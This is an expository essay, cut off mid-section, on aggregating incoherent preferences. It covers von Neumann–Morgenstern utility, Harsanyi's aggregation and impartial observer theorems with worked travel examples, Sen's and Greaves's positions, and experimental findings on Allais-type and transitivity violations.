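# Moral Aggregation and Incoherent Preferences

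## Preferences, orderings and utility

Moral aggregation is the step from facts about many individuals to a single judgement of what is better overall. Utilitarians do this by giving each person a number for each option, adding up the numbers, and favouring the option with the largest total. This method works only if each person's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by numbers, and people's actual preferences often are not.

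The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a case, due to Schumm, of a woman choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each box, A, B and C, holds one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers A to B because A has the more attractive red ball and she is indifferent between the two green balls and between the two blue ones. She prefers B to C because of the green ball alone, and C to A because of the blue ball alone. A utilitarian who wants to include her in the sum needs a number for each box, but no three numbers fit her preferences. If A gets a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C, then A gets a higher number than C, but she prefers C to A. No scores for the red balls fit either, because she likes the one in A more than the one in B, yet is indifferent between the one in C and either of them.

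If everyone else affected is evenly divided, the outcome depends on how her preferences are counted. A utilitarian could drop one of her three preferences, but the preferences themselves give no reason to drop one rather than another. Leaving her out would wrongly treat her as indifferent. A utilitarian could instead count what she would prefer after more thought, or what would benefit her most, but the sum would then not include her actual preferences.

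The problem is most serious for preference utilitarianism, which holds that a person's welfare is greater the more she gets what she wants, and that the right act produces the greatest total welfare. Few philosophers would count every want, because some rest on false beliefs, are self-defeating or aim at harm to others. Defenders of the view usually filter or refine preferences before counting them.

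### Orderings, preorders and gaps

A ≽ B means that an agent ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. Her preference relation is the set of all these pairwise comparisons, whether or not they are consistent with one another.

A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. An ordering is both complete and transitive. A preorder is transitive and reflexive, meaning that every option ranks at least as high as itself, but it may leave some pairs unranked. Neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds for an unranked pair, whereas both hold for a tie.

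Gaps and cycles in preferences cause different problems for choice. An option is best if it ranks at least as high as every alternative, and undominated if no alternative ranks strictly above it. Suppose someone prefers both A and B to C but cannot compare A with B. No option is best, but A and B are both undominated, so she can narrow her choice to those two. If her preferences instead form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, no option is best or even undominated, because each ranks strictly below another.

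When there are finitely many options, they can be assigned numbers that are higher for preferred options and equal for ties if and only if the preferences form an ordering. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that they record only the order of the options and not the distances between them, so they are useless for adding or averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. An even chance of getting either option in a pair has an average utility of 3 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. Because 5 is the highest of the four numbers, replacing it with 10 preserves the person's ranking of the options, but it raises the second average to 5, which is now higher than the first.

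### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Decision theorists use risky choices to construct utilities that represent how far apart outcomes are in preference, as well as their order. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes one that yields $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.2. If a function u assigns each outcome a number, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5·u($100) + 0.3·u($300) + 0.2·u($200).

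In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences over lotteries follow such a formula. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The four vNM axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can compare any two lotteries.
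- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her comparisons line up.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good, in her eyes, as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves her ranking as it was.

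Continuity looks false to many people when death is among the outcomes, because they think they would accept no chance of dying, however small, for $10. But the same people would cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a $10 note. Independence runs in both directions, from A and B to the mixtures and from the mixtures back to A and B. Without the second direction, someone could satisfy the first direction and the other three axioms and still have preferences that no expected-utility formula fits. Suppose she cares whether a lottery offers some chance of a prize but not how large the chance is. She prefers the prize to nothing but is indifferent between the prize for certain and an even chance of it. Those two options are the prize and nothing, each mixed half and half with the prize, so the second direction would require her to be indifferent between the prize and nothing.

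The theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A lottery over lotteries counts as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a > 0. The values of such a function are her vNM utilities.

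The proof also shows how to measure a person's utilities. Suppose she ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We assign 0 to the worst option, Amsterdam, and 1 to the best, Cardiff. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If she reaches it at 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 3/4.

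Independence lets us derive many of her other preferences from this one answer. Suppose she is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so we can replace Bangkok with that gamble. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, which she must like slightly less than a 0.4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers lotteries with a higher one.

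The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the measurement had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have been 4, and each new number would equal 4u + 1. The two lotteries just compared would have values of 2.5 and 2.6 instead of 0.375 and 0.4, in the same order. The ratios between differences also stay the same. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. A scale of this type is called an interval scale, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales are familiar examples.

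This freedom is harmless with one person, but with two it can decide which option has the higher total utility. Suppose Ann has the utilities above, and Ben has utility 1 for Amsterdam, 1/2 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. They must travel together, to Bangkok or to Cardiff. Bangkok totals 1.25 and Cardiff 1, so Bangkok wins. On Ann's second scale, which represents her preferences just as well, Bangkok totals 4.5 and Cardiff 5, so Cardiff wins, though nobody's preferences have changed. The arbitrary unit causes this reversal, since the arbitrary zero adds the same amount to both totals. So even perfectly coherent preferences do not determine how much one person's utility weighs against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory illustrates this with two people whose preferences agree over all options, including lotteries. The outcomes might range from torture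 to a dream come true for one of them, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

The vNM theorem starts with preferences, and its utility numbers only describe them. The numbers are not amounts of pleasure, which is what earlier economists had meant by utility.

### Choosing, judging and being better off

Economists and philosophers use "preference" for at least three different things, and the axioms are not equally plausible for each.

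"Preference" has three senses. The first is a disposition to choose, so to prefer soup to salad is to take the soup when both are on offer. The second is a judgement that one option is better than another, given everything the person thinks relevant. A smoker who judges that it would be better to stop but lights a cigarette anyway prefers smoking in the first sense and stopping in the second. The third is the person's betterness relation, which ranks options by how good they are for her. Somebody who gives up a career abroad to nurse her father may choose to stay and judge that staying is best, yet be worse off for it.

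Completeness is easy to satisfy if preferences are dispositions to choose, because a person who must take one of two options will take one. It is harder to satisfy if preferences are judgements, because she may have formed no view about how the options compare. The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so a cycle in someone's preferences would show only that they had failed to track what is better. On that view, the betterness relation among the ornaments is transitive, and the woman in the example is wrong about part of it.

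Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Daniel Hausman, in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012), argues that economists mostly do so too, and should. He distinguishes four everyday concepts of preference, including comparisons of enjoyment and favouring one group over another, and settles on what he calls total comparative evaluations, which are rankings based on every consideration the person judges relevant. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), rejects both Hausman's description of economics and his recommendation, and says that economists need no explicit definition of this kind. He may well be right about economics, where a model can be useful because it predicts well. A utilitarian seems to need a definition, however, because whether preferences should be added up depends on what they are.

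Preference utilitarianism faces the same difficulty. People have preferences about justice, strangers and what happens after they die, and these guide their choices as much as self-interest does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences observes, one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. A theorist who counts every preference that guides people's choices will count many that make no difference to how those people's own lives go.

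### Kinds of incoherence

Preferences are incoherent if they violate at least one vNM axiom or change with an irrelevant feature of how the options are presented. Calling preferences incoherent does not imply that they are irrational. Many people who violate independence see nothing wrong with their preferences after reflection, and they may be right. Four kinds of incoherence matter most for aggregation.

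| Kind | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Completeness | She cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. |
| Cycle | Transitivity | She prefers ornament box A to B, B to C, and C to A. |
| Violation of independence | Independence | She prefers a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. |
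| Dependence on framing | One ranking per set of options | Given $300, she takes a further sure $100 over an even chance of $200 or nothing; given $500, she takes an even chance of losing $200 or nothing over a sure loss of $100. |

The third example is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both lotteries. Independence implies that this change should not affect which lottery is preferred.

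In the framing example, both choices are between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. A separate reference article, also called *Decision Theory*, lists frame invariance first among the core principles of expected utility theory. This is the principle that equivalent descriptions should not alter preferences. The four axioms presuppose a single preference relation over lotteries, but a person who is sensitive to framing has one for each description. Each relation might satisfy all four axioms, which would leave the utilitarian with too many sets of utilities for her, rather than none, as in the ornament box example.

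Gaps in a person's preferences also differ in kind. Some reflect ignorance, and close in exactly one way once the person learns more or thinks harder. Others could close in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Some may never close, because the options differ in ways that the person cannot compare on a common scale. A person with the first kind of gap has a utility that somebody could in principle discover and include in a sum, but it is doubtful that people with the other two kinds have one.

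### Consistent people and consistent societies

Whether each person's preferences must be consistent is a separate question from whether the social ranking must be. In the Condorcet paradox, one voter ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Each voter has an ordering, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule produces a cycle. Conversely, if a society ranked its policies by the number of lives they save, that ranking would be an ordering however inconsistent the citizens' preferences were, though it would no longer aggregate those preferences.

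The majority's cycle has the same structure as the cycle over ornament boxes, with voters in place of colours. Philosophers since Plato, including Bishop Butler, have treated a divided mind as a small state, and a formal result from 1986 fits this comparison. Steedman and Krause showed that no rule for combining a person's rankings under separate considerations into one overall ranking can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always produce an ordering. A person might rank options consistently by cost, by beauty and by safety, and still have no consistent way of combining the three rankings. If people form preferences this way, some individual incoherence is itself an aggregation problem within a single person.

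A utilitarian ranks outcomes by total utility, and because totals are numbers, the social ranking is always an ordering. The utilities being summed come from individuals' preferences, so those preferences must be consistent. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the best-known argument from preferences to a utilitarian sum, imposes the vNM axioms on both individual and social preferences. A defence of the axioms for one person choosing for herself does not automatically apply to a society.

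## Harsanyi's theorem and what it requires of each person

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick wanted to maximise total happiness, but none of them gave much of an argument for adding it up. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He started from the vNM axioms and a principle of respecting unanimous preferences, and derived a weighted sum of individual utilities.

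### The theorem

Take a fixed population of n people, a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- The social preferences over the lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be vNM utilities for the n people, and W a vNM utility for society. Then there are weights b₁, …, bₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

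W(x) = b₁·u₁(x) + … + bₙ·uₙ(x) + c.

The constant does not affect the ranking. Harsanyi used "society" to refer to the value judgements that some particular person makes about social welfare, not to a collective mind. The premises constrain anyone who makes such judgements.

Pareto indifference allows zero and even negative weights. If Ann were the only member of society, a planner who always reversed her ranking of the options would satisfy all three premises. Strong Pareto rules out such a planner. It requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another if everyone does, and to strictly prefer it if at least one person also does. With strong Pareto in place of Pareto indifference, some set of positive weights fits.

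### A proof with two travellers

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that works almost entirely by swapping equally good options for one another. The proof can be applied to the travellers Ann and Ben. Ann's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, and Ben's were 1, 1/2 and 0. This time they can travel separately, and each cares only about their own destination. The outcome (Bangkok, Cardiff) has Ann in Bangkok and Ben in Cardiff. The aim is to find the social utility of sending both to Bangkok.

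1. Fix the social scale. (Cardiff, Amsterdam) gives both of them their favourite city, and (Amsterdam, Cardiff) gives both their least favourite. By strong Pareto every other outcome ranks between these two, so we assign them 1 and 0. Continuity of the social preferences then guarantees that (Bangkok, Bangkok) has some social utility x on this scale.
2. Compare two lotteries. L is an even chance of (Bangkok, Bangkok) or (Amsterdam, Cardiff). M is an even chance of (Bangkok, Cardiff) or (Amsterdam, Bangkok). Under both lotteries Ann has an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and Ben has an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. Both are therefore indifferent between L and M, and by Pareto indifference so is society.
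3. Keep Ben in Cardiff and vary Ann's trip. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Nothing changes for Ben, so society is indifferent too. Let w be the social utility of (Cardiff, Cardiff), where Ann gets her best city and Ben his worst. Then (Bangkok, Cardiff) has social utility 3/4·w + 1/4·0 = 3/4·w.
4. Keep Ann in Amsterdam and vary Ben's trip. Let v be the social utility of (Amsterdam, Amsterdam). By the same reasoning (Amsterdam, Bangkok) has social utility 1/2·v.
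5. Put the pieces together. L has an expected social utility of x/2, and M has (3/4·w + 1/2·v)/2. Society is indifferent between them, so x = 3/4·w + 1/2·v.

This is Ann's utility for Bangkok times w, plus Ben's times v. The same steps applied to (Cardiff, Amsterdam), whose social utility is 1, give w + v = 1. If w is 0.6 and v is 0.4, a joint trip to Bangkok scores 0.65 and a joint trip to Cardiff scores 0.6. If w is 0.8, the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so Cardiff ranks higher. The ranking flips at w = 2/3, and the premises don't determine whether w should be above or below that point.

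Step 2 contains most of the ethical content. Under L the two travellers do well or badly together, whereas under M one gets Bangkok and the other gets the worst city on their list. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake might prefer L, although neither Ann nor Ben prefers it. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this concern for equality as a principled reason to reject Pareto principles for lotteries.

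The proof also assumes that any destination for Ann can be combined with any destination for Ben. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind but did not state it until 1992. Other proofs do without it, but their weights may not be unique. Everyone must also accept the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where they are not.

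### Where the individual axioms come in

Step 3 uses a single number for Ann, 3/4, which exists only if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. She needs completeness to compare Bangkok with every mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam. Without it, there may be a range of mixtures about which she has no view, and no single point of indifference. She needs transitivity to have a best and a worst city for the ends of her scale. Continuity then ensures that she is indifferent between Bangkok and some mixture of the other two.

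The role of her independence is less obvious, because the substitutions in the proof rely on society's independence. A person who violated the axiom might still be indifferent at 3/4, but the 3/4 would then describe only that preference, and we could not use it to predict her others. We could still write down a weighted sum, but it would not reflect how she ranks lotteries in general. Harsanyi considered independence (in a version about mixtures of equivalent prospects) decisive in getting from ordinal to cardinal utility. He thought a complete ordering was necessary even for ordinal utility, and that continuity was almost trivial.

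A case in which only one person has strict preferences shows more directly what the theorem requires of each person. Suppose that everyone except Ann is indifferent among some set of lotteries. Strong Pareto then requires society to share all her strict preferences and indifferences over that set. If her preferences form a cycle, so do society's, and the second premise is false. The woman with the ornament boxes is enough to produce this contradiction in a population of millions, provided that nobody else cares which box she gets. A person who violates independence produces the same result. Replacing strong Pareto with Pareto indifference removes the contradiction, but then Ann's strict preferences don't constrain society at all.

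Gaps in a person's preferences are less damaging. If Ann cannot compare two lotteries, strong Pareto does not apply to them, so society can rank them either way without contradiction. But she then has no definite utility function to add to the sum.

Harsanyi knew that real people do not always satisfy the axioms, and gave a "love of danger" as an example. When they don't, he wrote, we may use the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. Others have weakened the axioms instead. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove a theorem of the same type in which neither the individual nor the social preorder must satisfy expected utility theory.

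### Whose utility counts for how much

Even when everyone is coherent, the weights may not be unique. If Ann had a twin with the same preferences, we could divide a combined weight of 0.6 between them in any proportion without changing the social ranking. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin describe the condition that rules this out: for each person, there must be a pair of lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not.

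The economist Amartya Sen raised the more serious objection that the theorem finds weights for only one given set of preferences. A planner could therefore give Ann's utility a weight of 0.8 while she likes Cardiff and 0.1 if she came to like Amsterdam, whereas a utilitarian would use the same weights whatever people wanted. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this objection by proving a version in which one set of weights covers every possible combination of vNM utilities. To get equal weights, d'Aspremont and Mongin add anonymity, the condition that permuting utilities among people does not change social value.

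I don't think anonymity can settle the matter alone, because it applies to numbers that someone has already chosen.

Ann's two scales gave opposite results, and someone still has to decide which one is comparable to Ben's. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives axioms that single out the convention of setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adding everyone's utilities. Under this convention, Ann and Ben would go to Bangkok. It would also give people with a great deal at stake the same weight as people with very little.

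Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome once argued that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey argued that it lets us derive them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that it does neither. The number w measures how much moving Ann from her worst city to her best matters to the person making the social judgement. That person can settle on w without believing there is a fact about who gains more. Harsanyi compared this to probability. A rational person acts as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, and a rational moral judge acts as if she compared utilities. But a planner who favoured Ann because she was his cousin would also act as if he made such comparisons, so Harsanyi's analogy does little to support equal treatment.

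If levels of well-being are comparable, one further premise is enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the Principle of Impartiality: outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good. Suppose that Ann at level 3 with Ben at level 7 is as good as the reverse. With the weights already built into the utilities,

u_Ann(3) + u_Ben(7) = u_Ann(7) + u_Ben(3).

Raising Ann from 3 to 7 therefore adds as much to the total as raising Ben from 3 to 7. The same holds for any two levels, so Ann's and Ben's utility functions differ only by a constant.

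### The impartial observer

In 1953, Harsanyi had published a different argument for the same conclusion. It uses an imagined observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The morally better outcome is the one this observer would prefer. The observer's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. Under what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, an observer certain to become Ann would rank lotteries as Ann does.

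Suppose the observer assigns 0 to being Ann in Amsterdam and 1 to being Ann in Cardiff, so that being Ann in Bangkok must get 0.75. Suppose also that being Ben gets 0.6 in Amsterdam and 0.4 in Cardiff, and therefore 0.5 in Bangkok. An equal chance of being either traveller is worth (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625 if both go to Bangkok and (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 if both go to Cardiff. The observer chooses Cardiff because the choice of city makes five times as much difference to the value of being Ann as to the value of being Ben.

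Even with an equal chance of being each person, the observer must still decide how being Ann compares with being Ben, so the problem of weights remains. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes both theorems as results about "weighted utilitarian" rules. The argument also still requires individuals to satisfy the axioms. If the observer's preferences satisfy the axioms and agree with Ann's whenever the observer is sure to be Ann, then Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms too.

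### Is vNM utility an amount of well-being?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem is about vNM utilities. Sen objected in the 1970s that the two might be different quantities, and Weymark developed the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen found the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.

Suppose that Ann's well-being would be 0 in Amsterdam, 9 in Bangkok and 16 in Cardiff, and that Ben's would be 16, 4 and 0. Suppose too that both are cautious about gambling with well-being, so that each one's vNM utility is a quarter of the square root of their well-being. This gives them the same utilities as before, including 3/4 for Ann (√9/4) and 1/2 for Ben (√4/4) in Bangkok, so with equal weights Harsanyi's formula still favours Bangkok. But total well-being is 13 in Bangkok and 16 in Cardiff, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being would prefer Cardiff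 to Bangkok.

Adding square roots gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. This is prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise that, given the theorem, the social formula therefore depends on the right attitude to risks with one's own well-being. The formula is utilitarian if that attitude is neutral and prioritarian if it is cautious.

One could complete Harsanyi's argument by defending neutrality about risk to well-being. Broome calls this view Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great. This implies that a coin toss that would either double a person's well-being or reduce it to zero is as good for them as keeping what they have, which Broome himself found implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending neutrality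 indirectly, on the grounds that impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk and neutrality is the symmetrical choice. But symmetry seems a weak reason to accept such a gamble, and someone who found caution reasonable could hold that everyone should be equally cautious.

Harsanyi never accepted that his argument had a gap. He replied that Sen would have us maximise a sum of vNM utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but argues that he was right not to be troubled by it. She asks what the figures 0, 9 and 16 could mean.

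Greaves compares amounts of well-being with the sizes of cubic packages. Everybody can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage does not settle whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. A cube that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide only if the phrase refers to the length of a side. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People could say which lives were better for those who lived them, but nothing fixed how much better. Harsanyi made the term precise by choosing the vNM scale, much as a physicist might decide to use "mass" for rest mass. If the theorem's premises hold, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true on this meaning.

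The dispute depends on whether another scale has a good claim to be the one people meant all along. A hedonist could count the just-noticeable steps of pleasure between two states, or measure the firing of some type of neuron. Greaves doubts that either would track how much a change matters to a person. Health economists ask how many years in one state are as good as a year in another, but this assumes that an extra year is worth the same however long one has already lived. The alternative that most threatens her view is to ask people to rank changes directly. If Ann judges that going from Amsterdam to Bangkok would improve her life more than going from Bangkok to Cardiff, she is comparing differences in well-being without mentioning risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard this as the most general method, because it places no substantive constraints on comparisons of well-being. Sen could take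 judgements like Ann's as evidence for his independent quantity, and Greaves, who calls her own conclusion tentative, would have to reply that they are too indefinite to fix a scale.

Her reply also makes coherence more important than it was for the older utilitarians. A person with chaotic preferences would still have a definite amount of well-being if such amounts came from counting pleasures. But if the vNM scale gives these amounts their meaning, the scale exists only where some ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms.

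### Betterness in place of preference

That ranking need not be the person's own. Broome reads Harsanyi's theorem as a theorem about betterness relations, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The first premise becomes that the relation of being better for each person satisfies the vNM axioms, the second that the relation of being better overall does, and the Pareto principle connects the two. The woman with the ornament boxes can keep her cyclic preferences, and all the premises can still be true as long as what is better for her is not also cyclic.

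If the theorem is about what is good for people, experiments in which their preferences violate independence would not refute it. The sum would also reflect people's good rather than their preferences. If everyone prefers one policy but another is better for everyone, the Pareto principle for betterness ranks the second policy higher.

We still need a reason why betterness for a person should satisfy the axioms. Transitivity is the easiest to defend, at least for those who agree with Broome that it is part of the meaning of "better than". Continuity is also fairly easy to defend. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that followers of the political philosopher John Rawls have most to gain from rejecting it, since they could then hold that no chance of extra income, however large, makes up for a risk to basic liberties. He doubts that continuity often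 fails in this way, because people accept tiny risks of great losses for small gains, as when they cross a street for $10.

Completeness is much less secure. A career in law might be neither better nor worse for someone than a career in music, nor exactly as good, and the meaning of "better" does not rule this out. If so, the ordering of what is good for her is itself incomplete, and clearer thinking would not complete it.

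Independence raises a different difficulty, because it concerns how good a lottery is for someone before anybody knows the result. A hedonist can say that a lottery is as good for a person as its expected pleasure. This rule satisfies all four axioms, as does any other rule that uses an expectation, such as the expected square root of pleasure. But it assumes that expectations are the right way to value risks, and somebody who gives extra weight to the worst possible result would disagree. A defender of Greaves's view cannot appeal to expected well-being either. That view uses the ranking of lotteries to define amounts of well-being, so those amounts cannot explain why the ranking satisfies independence, and the axiom needs a separate argument about value.

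On the simplest preference theory of well-being, A is better for a person than B exactly when she prefers A to B. This theory cannot use Broome's escape, because it makes every cycle in her preferences a cycle in what is better for her. Greaves notes that the preference and betterness readings are equivalent on such a theory, so moving from one to the other gains nothing. If a preference utilitarian also thinks that "better than" is transitive by definition, the case of the ornament boxes would refute the theory.

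The preference theorist can reply, as Harsanyi did, that only some preferences determine what is good for a person, such as those that survive full information and careful reasoning. Well-being can then differ in structure from actual preference, but these conditions do not obviously produce a complete ranking, or one that satisfies independence. A well-informed person may still be unable to choose between law and music, and may still prefer the sure $2,400 in the Allais case after someone has explained the axiom to her.

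## How people's preferences break the axioms

Some people keep their incoherent preferences even after hearing the case for the axioms. Economists and psychologists have studied how many people do this, and for which axioms, since the 1950s. Much of the dispute is about whether inconsistent choices come from inconsistent preferences.

### Independence

Allais ran the first well-known test. According to Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, most subjects chose 1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also chose a 10% chance of 5 million over an 11% chance of 1 million.

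In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the Allais choices with smaller prizes. They asked 72 students and university staff hypothetical questions with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. In the first choice, 82% preferred the sure 2,400 to the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Of the respondents, 61% made both majority choices.

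No utility function fits that pair of choices. If someone with utilities u takes the sure 2,400, then

u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) + 0.66·u(2400) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.66·u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0).

If she also takes the 33% chance of 2,500, then

0.33·u(2500) + 0.67·u(0) > 0.34·u(2400) + 0.66·u(0).

Subtracting 0.66·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.34·u(2400),

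which contradicts the earlier result whatever values u takes. Supposing that she is very averse to risk doesn't help, because in expected utility theory risk aversion only changes the shape of u.

The Allais paradox appears less reliably than its fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and found the paradox mostly where the prizes were large and hypothetical, where the middle prize was close to the top one, and where experimenters described each lottery as a plain list of prizes and probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's problem has all of these features. Where the risky lotteries divided their probability equally between the best and worst prizes, people tended to make the opposite pair of choices. That pair also violates independence, so this finding is stronger evidence against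 a single, universal type of violation than it is for expected utility.

A related effect, the common ratio effect, shows how noise can look like a violation. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% chose the certain 3,000. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 4,000 option. The second choice only divides both chances of winning by four, so independence requires the same preference in both cases.

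Suppose someone satisfies independence and slightly prefers the sure 3,000, but picks it only 80% of the time because she sometimes slips. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, which makes slips more likely. Under the logistic rule that economists often use to turn such gaps into choice frequencies, she would pick the safer option only 59% of the time in the scaled-down problem. She would then choose "safe, then risky" in 33% of trials and "risky, then safe" in only 12%. An experimenter could easily mistake this imbalance for a preference. Such noise moves each person's choices towards an even split but not past it, so it probably can't explain the whole swing from 20% to 65%. It also doesn't explain the 2,400 problem, where the gap in expected utility is the same in both choices.

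To get around this difficulty, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked participants for valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. A participant might say how large the prize in the 80% gamble would have to be to match a given sure sum, and then answer the same question for the scaled-down gambles. Independence implies that the two answers are equal. Random slips make some answers too high and others too low, but under common assumptions they cancel out in the average difference. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect seems to reveal.

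### Transitivity

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky looked for preference cycles using five gambles. The first offered $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble offered 25 cents less than the one before, but its chance of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last offered $4.00 with probability 11/24. Expected winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Tversky showed the probabilities as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out.

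Tversky expected some people to take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because they would ignore the small difference in probability. When comparing the first gamble with the last, they would notice the large difference in probability and take the likelier win. These choices form a cycle. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to the pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the options they picked more often in each pair formed a cycle.

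Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to this last inference. Suppose a person's mood varies, so that she ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A a third of the time, and C over A over B a third of the time. She has an ordering at every moment, yet over many trials she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices form a cycle in the same way as majority votes in the Condorcet paradox, with moments in place of voters.

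A stricter test is available. In any mood in which she would pick A over B and B over C, she would also pick A over C. It follows that, however her moods are distributed,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

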